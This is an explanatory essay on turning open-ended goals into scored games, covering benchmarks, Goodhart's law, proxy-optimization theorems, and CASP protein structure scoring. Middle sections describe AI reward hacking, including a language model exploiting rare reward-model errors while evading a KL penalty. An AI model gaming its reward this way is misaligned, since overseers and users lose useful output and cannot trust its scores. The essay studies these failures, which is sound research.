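# What gets lost when open-ended goals are turned into games with clear scores

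## How a goal is turned into a game with a score

Formalization means replacing a broad aim with a task that has defined inputs, permitted outputs and a score. The score is the number or pass/fail verdict used to judge an attempt. Biologists who wanted to understand proteins set up a contest to predict the shapes that proteins fold into. Chemists looking for medicines rank molecules by properties that a computer can calculate, and some mathematicians now write proofs in a language that lets a computer check each step. These tasks resemble games because they have legal moves and a way to win. Several of them have produced results that less formal work on the same aim had not, but they also leave things out.

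An open-ended goal has no complete, agreed test of success. In a talk, Andreas Stuhlmüller, founder of the research organization Ought, contrasted such goals with ones that are easy to check. Anyone can see who won a game of Go, and a company can read its revenue off its accounts. Designing a great board game, or increasing the value that a company creates for the world, is harder to judge, because much of the work is figuring out what doing well would mean. Stuhlmüller also imagines a person choosing between laser eye surgery and glasses. One expert says that the risks outweigh the benefits, another says that the surgery will pay for itself within ten years, and the person can't tell which answer is better. In practice people use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. Anything that matters to the goal but doesn't affect the score is an omitted feature.

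Researchers produce scores in a few standard ways. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, used to compare methods. In a blind competition, the organizers also keep the correct answers secret until the entrants have submitted their own. A verifier is a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Verifiers matter for AI because they can compute the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that changes a system so that it earns more of a numerical reward. A reward computed by a verifier, with no human judging the answers, is called a verifiable reward. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, was trained this way. As the essayist Venkatesh Rao describes it, the system tried to prove or disprove millions of mathematical statements, and a checker passed or failed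 each proof.

### Five steps from an aim to a score

Some goals lose almost nothing when they are turned into a game with a score. Winning at Go is one example, because the score measures exactly what the player wants to achieve. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won.

A hypothetical hospital advice line, where nurses take calls from people with worrying symptoms, is a harder case. The hospital runs the line to keep callers safe and get them treatment when they need it, but it scores the nurses by how many calls they close per hour. The score has some merit, since callers get no help while they're on hold. But to use it, the hospital has to make five decisions, and each can leave out part of the original goal.

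The first decision is which part of the goal to work on. The hospital picks the handling of incoming calls. This leaves out people who never call, perhaps because they don't realize that their symptoms are serious, and whatever happens after the nurse hangs up. Research fields narrow their aims in the same way. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a task as one particular specification of a problem, as a dataset represents it, so the same problem can be specified in many other ways. In 1966 the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave some students a single summer to build a large part of an artificial visual system. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts this as an example of the field's early overpromising. The ImageNet Challenge, the main computer vision contest of the 2010s, had a much narrower task. Programs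 had to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 categories, including 90 breeds of dog that the organizers added to make the task harder. A program can win at ImageNet without judging distance or following movement, which are also part of seeing.

The next step is to fix the inputs and the permitted outputs. The nurse can hear the caller but can't see a rash. Suppose she must file each call under one of three headings: stay at home, see a doctor, or go to hospital now. If she thinks "probably nothing, but ring me tomorrow if the fever hasn't gone", no heading fits. This is why Rao calls formalization a kind of compression. Before anyone can play, someone has to decide what the pieces are and what counts as a move, and everything else becomes background. ImageNet allows one correct label per photograph, although according to one estimate cited by Freiesleben and Zezulka, about 20% of the photographs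 have several plausible labels.

Then the hospital needs a measure of success, and under calls closed per hour, good advice and bad advice count the same. For a benchmark the measure is typically an average error. Take a model $f$ and $n$ test inputs $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, and let $\ell$ be a rule that assigns a penalty to each wrong answer. The score is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

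If two answers get the same penalty under $\ell$, the difference between them doesn't affect the score, however much it matters to the person who wanted the answer. ImageNet's organizers gave a model five guesses per photograph and counted it right if the official label was among them, which partly makes up for the single-label rule. Freiesleben and Zezulka show that this can still give odd results, for example when the label is "miniature schnauzer". A model that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks, while one that guesses standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign and Irish terrier fails, even though all five of its guesses are reasonable for a photograph of a dog sitting in a street.

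The score also depends on the test cases. If the managers count calls during one week in June, they will see few winter infections. A caller whose indigestion is really a heart attack may not ring that week, and if he does, his will be one call among hundreds. ImageNet's curators collected photographs through web searches, had at least ten paid workers label each one, and discarded those the workers disagreed on. This made the answers more reliable, but presumably it also removed many of the photographs that people find hard. The choice of test cases matters even in Go. The program KataGo plays far better than any human under normal conditions, yet Rao recounts how another Go program found a strange strategy that beat versions of it at extremely high rates. Winning was still the whole aim, but KataGo's record against ordinary opponents included no opponent that played this way.

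Finally, someone decides what they can conclude from a high score, often without noticing that this is a decision. Suppose that over a week one nurse closes fourteen calls an hour and her colleague closes nine. The first nurse would probably close more calls in another week like it, but the count is no evidence of whether her callers are better off. If the hospital pays her a bonus for her score, it also assumes that the bonus won't change how nurses treat callers. That assumption is risky because a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it (Goodhart's law).

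Freiesleben and Zezulka similarly rank the conclusions people draw from benchmarks, from most modest to most ambitious. The most modest is that a model will do about as well on new cases of the same kind. That is safe if the test data are independent of the model, are drawn independently from one distribution, and are numerous enough. It takes further evidence to conclude that the model would do well on other benchmarks, or at the task in general, or that anyone should act on the score.

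Between 2010 and 2015, the reported error rate on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, fell from 28.2% to 3.57%. Benjamin Recht and colleagues later rebuilt the dataset by the original procedure. The models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. So ImageNet scores are decent evidence that one model classifies images better than another, but much weaker evidence of how often either will be wrong.

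People can also read too much into low scores. In the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, researchers submitted 160 models that used surveys of more than 4,200 families to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model scored 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. The scores may be low because the sample was too small or because the surveys missed whatever would have made prediction possible, so they don't establish that lives are unpredictable.

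### What the conversion gains

Speech recognition researchers tried for years to do without an agreed score. The linguist Mark Liberman tells the story in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the engineer. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter attacking speech recognition researchers. Pierce wrote that the typical researcher had an inspiration, built an elaborate machine that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and learned nothing definite from it. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment". He also thought that a general dictation machine was impossible without something like a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. After the letter, most American companies and universities either left the field or retreated to very limited problems.

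Jelinek, who joined IBM in 1972, kept working on general dictation and found a way to answer the accusation. His group compared algorithms on the same training and test material, using a measure chosen in advance and calculated by computer. In 1986 Charles Wayne, who was starting a new speech programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, turned this into a competition between research groups. Liberman calls it the common task method. At first the agency mainly wanted to persuade sceptics that it wasn't funding glamour and deceit. Many researchers complained that the constant testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten.

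Besides reassuring sceptics, this approach let newcomers start work at once, because the task and the data were already there. Funders could see slow progress, so they kept funding the work through decades when no profitable application was in sight. Small improvements also added up, and Liberman writes that by 2010 speech recognition and machine translation were workable for many purposes without any major breakthrough. Pierce had wanted the science of language to come before the engineering. With a score, engineers could make progress before anyone had settled what understanding speech consists of, and the tools they built then became useful to linguists.

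Protection against self-deception is probably the least obvious gain. Researchers who choose their own test after seeing their results can nearly always find one that makes their work look good, but they can't do this when someone else computes the score on hidden data. For this reason, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) recommends common tasks with a secret test set and impartial third parties to run the evaluation. It also warns that communities that adopt this method can end up focusing only on optimizing one measure.

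In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho credits the recent speed of machine learning to three habits: researchers share their data, they share their code, and they compete on challenges with a public dataset, a fixed measure and a leaderboard. Someone who hears of a new result can often rerun the experiment within minutes, modify it and see whether the score improves. Donoho thinks other methods would have produced many of the past decade's advances even if deep learning had not taken off in 2012. This is hard to test. Some of the effect probably also runs the other way, since a field can only hold such a challenge if its problem already has answers that a referee can check, and quick progress on such problems may have been possible anyway.

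It is somewhat surprising that benchmarks allow reliable comparison. Under statistical theory, test sets should be kept hidden, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet and tuned models against them for years. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts nearly all of the standard complaints about this practice but points out that the rankings held up. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot to be as unlike ImageNet as possible at the same size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt doesn't expect rankings of language models to be as reliable. Nobody outside the developer knows what data a given model was trained on, and on benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding a few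 weak models to the comparison can change which one ranks first.

Institutions want comparability for other reasons. Metrics strip out detail so that measurements can be used outside the setting where they were made. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen granted in a talk that metrics are often essential for detecting discrimination and preventing corruption, according to the Tanner Humanities Center's *Thi Nguyen on gamification, scoring systems, and value capture* (2026). A hospital that counts calls can at least learn that one of its sites leaves people waiting for an hour.

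### The goal inside the game and the purpose of playing

A distinction from the philosophy of games helps clarify what a score is for. In *The Elements of Sport*, Bernard Suits (1973) identified three goals of a long-distance runner: to cross the finish line before the others, to win, and to take part in a race. A runner who crosses the line first by cutting across the infield hasn't won. Taking part is a goal people have in life, like wealth or glory, and strictly speaking isn't part of the game. Suits concluded that to play a game is to pursue some state of affairs under rules that forbid the more efficient means, and to accept those rules just because they make the activity possible.

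In *Games*, Nguyen distinguishes a player's goal, which is what they aim at during play, from their purpose, which is their reason for playing at all. For a professional poker player who is in it for the money, the two are the same. For someone who starts a game of charades at a party, the goal is to win and the purpose is to have fun. A host who wins by playing so aggressively that everyone is miserable has achieved the goal but not the purpose. The two can even conflict. Nguyen's *Games and the Art of Agency* (2019) describes a racquetball player who is evenly matched with his wife. He tries hard to win every game, but he turns down free lessons from a professional because if he won all of them, neither he nor his wife would enjoy playing.

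Benchmarks have the same two layers. The goal of a team that enters the ImageNet Challenge is a low error rate, and its purpose, at least officially, is to make computers better at recognizing what is in pictures. Benchmarks also forbid shortcuts, such as training the model on the test answers, which would be the quickest route to a perfect score. Runners keep off the infield only because a rule forbids it, but a benchmark's organizers forbid training on the answers because a model that had memorized them could get a perfect score and still be useless on new photographs.

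Guests at a party can also forget the points once the game ends. The hospital needs its purpose fulfilled, and a nurse can score well all day without fulfilling it. If her pay depends on the count, her own goal and purpose may coincide, as they do for the poker player, but whether the hospital's purpose is fulfilled still depends on what happens to the callers. She may even come to care about the count for its own sake, which Nguyen calls value capture in *Précis of Games*.

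## Why omitted features suffer when a score is optimized

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that patterns in data tend to break down once someone puts pressure on them "for control purposes". The best-known version of Goodhart's law, about measures that become targets, is a later rewording that Marilyn Strathern popularized in 1997, as Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) recount in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. Neither version explains why the patterns break down or whether this does any harm.

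*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, including regressional and extremal Goodhart. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for whatever makes the score differ from the goal. The nurse who closed the most calls last week is probably quick, but she probably also had easy callers. In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the score into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Among nurses who close between five and ten calls an hour, the faster ones may well be more skilled, but nobody can close forty calls an hour and still listen to the callers.

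Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises the score in a way that doesn't advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a program that learns to score written answers. Informative answers tend to be long, so the program may learn to reward length, and selecting on its scores then yields longer answers that are no better. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different aims acts on the measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) mentions a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

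Manheim and Garrabrant think the regressional effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure. Whether omitted features get worse is a separate question, and it depends a lot on whether people shift effort towards the score or pick the best-scoring existing option.

### Moving effort towards the score

Take a worker with ten units of effort and two tasks, only one of which counts towards the score. Call the effort on the scored task $a$ and the effort on the other task $b$, and suppose that

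$$\text{true value} = \sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}, \qquad \text{score} = \sqrt{a}, \qquad a + b \le 10.$$

The square roots represent diminishing returns, since the first hour on a neglected task usually achieves more than the tenth. The worker starts with one unit on each task and eight idle.

| Stage | $a$ | $b$ | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All idle effort goes to $a$ | 9 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
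| The worker strips $b$ as well | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Best possible division | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |

While the worker has idle effort, raising the score also raises the true value, which doubles from 2 to 4. After that, the worker can only raise the score by taking effort away from $b$. At first, moving a little effort destroys three times as much value as it adds, and the ratio gets worse as $b$ shrinks. The true value falls from 4 to 3.16 while the score rises from 3 to 3.16. A manager who watched only the score would see a large improvement followed by a small one.

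The final true value is still higher than the initial one, because $b$ can't fall below zero. But suppose the worker can also do damage, for instance by running a machine without servicing it. Each unit of damage lowers the true value by one and frees one more unit of effort for $a$. After two units of damage, the score is $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.46$, its highest so far, but the true value is $3.46 - 2 = 1.46$, lower than it was at the start.

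Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a state of the world has $L$ attributes that a person cares about, and the person's utility $U$ rises with each of them. A resource constraint limits which states are feasible, so past some point, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. The person gives a robot a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one. The robot then moves through feasible states to make the proxy as high as possible.

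The theorem requires that, for every level $u$, the feasible states with utility of at least $u$ form a compact set. Loosely, this means that any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or bad. Under that condition, a robot optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility to any level $u$ or below, however low, if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary, because without it a robot could pursue some incomplete proxy to the limit while utility kept returning to a fixed level.

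The main step of the proof starts with the state that has the highest proxy among feasible states with utility of at least $u$. (Compactness guarantees that there is one.) Lowering an omitted attribute slightly frees resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy is then higher than in any feasible state with utility of at least $u$. So a robot that pushes the proxy to its maximum, by whatever search method, must end up in states where utility is below $u$.

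Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a content recommendation system. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only the first two in the proxy. True utility rises for a while, levels off and then drops quickly. In the simulation, users and designers end up worse off than at the start no matter which two of the four attributes the proxy includes.

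This result is about the limit of optimization. It doesn't establish how soon the decline begins or how far real attributes can fall. In the square-root example, the floor at zero keeps the loss small, but a nurse who rushes a caller with a heart attack can do a great deal of harm in one call.

Another limitation is that the theorem covers only proxies that omit an attribute. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report this objection in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. It comes from a review by Neth, who suggests studying proxies that respond to every attribute but are simpler than what people really value. Cross and colleagues find that such proxies can be catastrophic too. Their simplest example, which doesn't use attributes, is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. People rate the setting where both trains go straight at 0.9, two slower settings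 at 0.7 and 0.4, and a crash at 0. An AI system that agrees about the first three but rates the crash at 1 has only one value wrong, but it will crash the trains if it optimizes hard enough. In general, if people rate no state as perfect, any test that tolerates even one misjudged state can let through a catastrophic proxy. This result is about the worst proxy that could pass, not how likely a training process is to produce it.

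### Why many contracts have no bonus

Economists had reached the central idea decades earlier, while trying to explain why employers use bonuses so little. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that commercial construction contracts often reward finishing on time, but home remodelling contracts rarely do, even though delays are common and can make homeowners miserable.

In their model, the contractor divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and things like courtesy and attention to detail, which she can't. Like many people, the contractor is happy to do a certain amount of work without extra pay and doesn't mind how it is divided, so under a fixed wage the homeowner can ask for some of each. Once she offers even the smallest bonus for speed, the contractor attends only to speed. If a job without care is worthless to her, the best contract has no bonus, even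 when the contractor doesn't mind risk. Commercial buyers can write down quality standards and check them, so they lose less by offering a bonus for speed.

The pattern in building contracts fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that homeowners also change their plans a lot during the work, and each change would void a clause about the completion date.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems. They assume that a system's behaviour depends partly on its evaluation, with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and partly on the true goal. They prove that such a system always puts too little effort into what the evaluation omits, at least when effort is equally productive everywhere. They describe this problem as structural and say that no patch will remove it.

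In the square-root example, such a system would maximize $\sqrt{a} + (1-\lambda)\sqrt{b}$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it chooses $a = 8$ and $b = 2$, which gives a true value of 4.24, about 5% below the best possible. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the true value is 3.46, a loss of 23%. So the distortion may be inevitable, but it can be small, and giving the goal itself some weight recovers most of the loss in this example.

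Wang and Huang also expect the problem to grow as AI systems use more tools, because any two tools can go wrong in combination. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of possible faults that evaluators check shrinks towards zero. But that share counts every fault equally, and evaluators who know which few combinations matter most could check only a small share of the pairs and still catch the faults that cause most of the harm.

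### Picking the best of many candidates

Suppose instead that someone scores 1,000 existing candidates and picks the winner. These could be job applicants, or molecules that might become drugs. Let the score $S$ and the true value $V$ both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let their correlation be $\rho$ (drug researchers call a correlation of this kind predictive validity). Then

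$$V = \rho S + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,E,$$

where $E$ stands for everything about a candidate's value that the score misses. $E$ is independent of $S$ and averages zero. The highest of 1,000 standard normal scores is about 3.24 on average, so the winner's expected value is about $3.24\rho$.

With $\rho = 0.5$, that comes to 1.62, which is half what the score suggests but still far above average. The winner's expected $E$ is zero, so the omitted features fail to improve but don't get worse, as they did when the worker stripped $b$. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. In this model, a team that did so would get very tall players who were about average in every respect unrelated to height.

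A better score helps much more than a larger search. Raising $\rho$ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the winner's expected value from 1.62 to 1.94. Getting almost the same result with the old score would take about 10,000 candidates, since the highest of 10,000 scores averages 3.85 and half of that is 1.93. A larger search helps less because the top score grows very slowly with the number of candidates $N$, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, as *Photons = Tokens* (2026) notes. That paper treats the score as true value plus independent noise, so only a fraction $\rho^2$ of the winner's advantage in score is real. It calls the rest "pure gaming", though in a simple search like this one the rest is luck, since nobody is manipulating the score.

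### Errors that are usually small and occasionally huge

The arithmetic above relies on normal distributions, in which extreme errors are very rare. Suppose instead that a score is exactly right except that, for one candidate in a thousand, a software fault adds 10 points. A search of 100 candidates will usually include no faulty scores, and the winner's expected true value is about 2.27. A search of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one, in which case a faulty candidate wins, and its true value is usually ordinary. The winner's expected true value therefore drops to about 1.37, which is worse than in the smaller search. With 10,000 candidates, about ten are faulty, and the search in effect picks the best of those ten, for an expected true value of about 1.5.

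In this example, the true value of the selected candidate recovers once the search is large enough, because every fault adds the same amount to the score and true value decides between the faulty candidates. If errors can be arbitrarily large, there may be no recovery. A distribution is heavy-tailed when the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider scores that are the sum of true value and an independent error. If the error has a much heavier tail than true value, and some technical conditions hold, the expected true value of candidates scoring above a threshold falls back to the population average as the threshold rises. A huge score then nearly always comes from a huge error, so it carries almost no information about true value. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has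 no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit.

The same problem affects a standard safeguard in AI training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people will like, then train a language model to earn high predicted ratings. They usually subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the language model's behaviour departs from how it behaved before this training. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, this penalty may not help. The language model can behave as before nearly all the time and, very rarely, produce an answer that the reward model vastly overrates. Its average reward can then be arbitrarily high while the penalty stays close to zero and its answers become no more useful.

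Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked light-tailed overall, although one test was ambiguous. This suggests that heavy tails aren't the usual cause of trouble. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had nonetheless found that hard optimization against small reward models made answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because errors and true value aren't independent.

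Dependence can do damage even when errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of value. In a counterexample from the same paper, a score is exact for unusually good or bad candidates but noisy for those within one standard deviation of the average. The highest scores then belong almost entirely to mediocre candidates who got lucky. As the threshold rises, the expected value of those above it approaches 1 and stays there. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but a high threshold favours the upper end of the mediocre group.)

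*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further is useless and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong version in which large errors in the measure tend to occur where the true value is low, as if the sellers with the worst products advertised the most. Selecting for the highest scores then drives the true value to its minimum. In their example this happens faster when the error has a lighter tail, so the weight of the tail can't by itself determine the outcome.

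### Hackable proxies

AI researchers use the term reward hacking for raising a reward in ways that don't serve, or that harm, the intended goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average. Let $J_1$ be the true reward and $J_2$ the proxy. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

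$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Otherwise, it is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If it earns reward for both the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable even though it omits the kitchen. A robot that skips a rewarded room can at most clean the kitchen instead, so a policy with a higher proxy reward is never worse for the owner. As a rough rule, a designer can leave details out if all of them together matter less than any single thing the reward includes.

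This no longer holds if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, half the time, earns a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.5. One that cleans the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen always earns a lower proxy reward, 0.4, but a higher true reward, 1.4. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are allowed, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or ranks all policies equally. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often the robot takes each action in each situation. In a two-dimensional picture, policies with equal reward lie along straight lines. If the lines for the proxy and the true reward aren't parallel, they cross, and near the crossing one can move in a direction that raises one reward and lowers the other. The problem remains even among policies with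 nearly the best possible reward.

With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem's condition that the list contain two policies that behave differently. The policies' action frequencies must also not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward function can only rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order or all as equal, so no proxy can merge some distinctions between policies and keep others.

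The impossibility result rules out a general guarantee that a simplified reward is safe to pursue by any available policy, but Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking. Their definition does not depend on how large the loss is or how likely training is to find it, and it includes even harmless pairs of proxy and true rewards. For example, a dishwashing reward counts as hackable because a robot that solved climate change and left the dishes dirty would score badly on it while doing enormous good, but nobody needs to worry that training will produce such a robot. For evidence of how often things go wrong, they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who designed imperfect rewards for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five.

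*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking less strictly. It counts an optimized policy as hacking only when the true reward ends up lower than under a base policy, such as typical human driving. Whether the worker with ten units of effort is hacking therefore depends on the base policy. The final value of 3.16 is an improvement if the worker had been mostly idle and producing 2, but it is hacking if the worker had been dividing the effort evenly and producing 4.47. This definition is probably closer to what people mean by the term, but it requires someone to decide what the normal alternative is.

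### When omission is harmless

Sometimes work on the scored task makes the omitted one easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse a teacher whose bonus depends on tests of basic skills, when nobody can measure how well the pupils learn to think. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the value of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking. Let $C_{12}$ be the amount by which extra effort on one raises the teacher's marginal cost of effort on the other, and let $C_{22}$ be how quickly the marginal cost of teaching thinking rises with effort on it. If the teacher does some of both, the best bonus has the same sign as

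$$B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

If the two kinds of teaching compete for the teacher's time, $C_{12}$ is positive, and the bonus should be smaller than the value of basic skills alone would suggest, or there may be a case for no bonus at all. If teaching one well makes the other easier to teach, $C_{12}$ is negative, and the unmeasured skill is a reason to pay a larger bonus.

Leaving a feature out of a score also does little harm when people were already producing little of it. If John Pierce's complaints about early speech recognition were fair, there was little for a common score to remove.

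Even the kind of collapse Goodhart described can be harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that when the goal and the score's error are both normally distributed, the correlation between score and goal among candidates above a threshold falls to zero as the threshold rises. But if the goal varies more than the error, the average value of those candidates keeps rising, which they call benign Goodhart. If a university admits only the top one in a thousand applicants by test score, the scores may barely predict who does best in the class, but the class can still be much stronger than one chosen at random.

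Planning is harder when a feature improves with the score at first but competes with it later. Learning arithmetic probably helps children reason, until lessons turn into drill for the test. Test results can keep rising through that change, so a school that looks only at them can't tell when to stop trying to raise them.

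## Protein structure prediction: scoring a single static structure

Since 1994, a contest called CASP has scored computer programs on how well they predict the shapes of proteins. Since 2020, the best predictions for single proteins have often been about as accurate as laboratory measurements. With scores near the maximum, we can check how much progress biologists have also made toward the wider aim of understanding proteins.

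A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. A typical chain has a few hundred amino acids, which biologists call residues. Most chains fold into a compact shape soon after the cell makes them, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. An enzyme that digests starch, for example, has a groove that a starch molecule fits into.

### Three questions about folding

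People have used the phrase "protein folding problem" for at least three questions: which structure a given sequence of amino acids will adopt, which physical forces make that structure more stable than the alternatives, and how a loose chain finds its final shape so quickly.

Around 1960 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues unfolded an enzyme with chemicals. When they removed the chemicals, the enzyme refolded and worked again, with no help from a cell. So the sequence must contain enough information to fix the structure, at least for that enzyme. Anfinsen concluded that a protein settles into the state with the lowest free energy, roughly the most stable one. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) points out that his statement of the problem also assumed that each sequence has only one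 folded, working shape.

The puzzle about the folding path comes from a calculation that Cyrus Levinthal made famous in 1969. If each of 100 residues can take just three positions, the chain has $3^{100}$ possible shapes, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$. A chain that tried ten trillion shapes a second would need more than $10^{27}$ years to try them all. Many real proteins fold in less than a second, so they can't be searching at random.

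These questions seemed to belong together because the obvious way to predict a protein's structure was to work out the forces and then simulate the chain, which would also reveal a good deal about why and how the protein adopts that structure. But only the question of which structure it adopts had many known answers. Laboratories can determine a protein's structure with X-ray crystallography or cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), and they deposit the atomic coordinates in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

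### How CASP scores a prediction

Gilson, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* that before CASP, researchers usually tested their programs on proteins whose structures were already public, which risked biasing the predictions towards the known results. CASP is a blind competition, so its organizers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures aren't yet public. Contestants receive each protein's sequence and submit predicted coordinates by a deadline. Independent assessors, who can't compete in the part they judge, then compare the submissions with the experimental structure. Fifty-six laboratory groups supplied 101 targets for the 2024 round, CASP16, and 110 research groups submitted more than 128,000 predictions.

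The best-known score for single proteins is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. It uses one atom per residue, the alpha carbon, which is part of the chain's backbone. A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and looks for the placement that brings as many of these atoms as possible within a chosen distance of their true positions. It repeats the search for distances of 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and neighbouring alpha carbons are about 3.8 Å apart.) If $P_d$ is the percentage of atoms within $d$ ångströms, then

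$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}.$$

A perfect prediction scores 100. In a simplified example, a tiny protein has ten residues, and one placement is best for all four distances. The predicted atoms lie 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.5, 1.8, 3, 3.5, 6 and 12 Å from where they should be.

| Distance allowed | Atoms within it | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Å | 4 | 40 |
| 2 Å | 6 | 60 |
| 4 Å | 8 | 80 |
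| 8 Å | 9 | 90 |

The average of the percentages is 67.5. If the worst atom were 40 Å out instead of 12, the score would still be 67.5. The same change would raise the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), an older measure that squares each error before averaging, from 4.6 Å to 12.9 Å. The tolerance is useful because one loose tail shouldn't make a good prediction look worthless, but it also means that moving an atom from 0.9 Å to 0.1 Å doesn't improve the score.

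GDT_TS ignores side chains, which distinguish amino acids from each other and often touch a drug. Assessors use additional measures that include them. Less obviously, the way the organizers divide up proteins can hide errors in how the parts are arranged. Suppose a protein has two equal halves joined by a hinge. A program predicts each half perfectly but gets the angle so wrong that, when one half is aligned with the real structure, every atom in the other is more than 8 Å off. The whole protein scores 50, but if the assessors score each half separately, both get 100 despite the wrong angle.

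CASP assessors sometimes split proteins in this way, into "evaluation units". This is reasonable because the joints are often flexible, and a joint's angle in a crystal may differ from its angle in a cell. In CASP16, 42 of the 54 units were whole proteins. Where the assessor split a protein, all but two of the joints were probably flexible.

Whichever measure the assessors use, the answer to the original task is one set of coordinates. A contestant's score does not depend on explaining why the protein takes that shape or how it folds into it.

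### AlphaFold2 and the limit of the score

In 2018 and 2020, two versions of AlphaFold, a program from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), each made predictions much more accurate. AlphaFold2, the 2020 version, first searches databases for related sequences in other organisms. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often persists only when a matching mutation occurs in the other, so positions that change together across species are probably close together in space. A neural network trained on structures from the Protein Data Bank combines these clues with what it has learned about protein geometry. It then outputs coordinates and an estimate of their accuracy at each residue, without simulating how the chain folds.

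At CASP14, in 2020, the median of the best scores on each target rose above 90. It rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, even though AlphaFold3 came out in between. Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who organize CASP, think scores have leveled off because most predictions already agree with experiment about as closely as experimental error allows. The main remaining difficulty was protein size. Of the 21 units whose best score was below 90, only three came from proteins with fewer than 500 residues.

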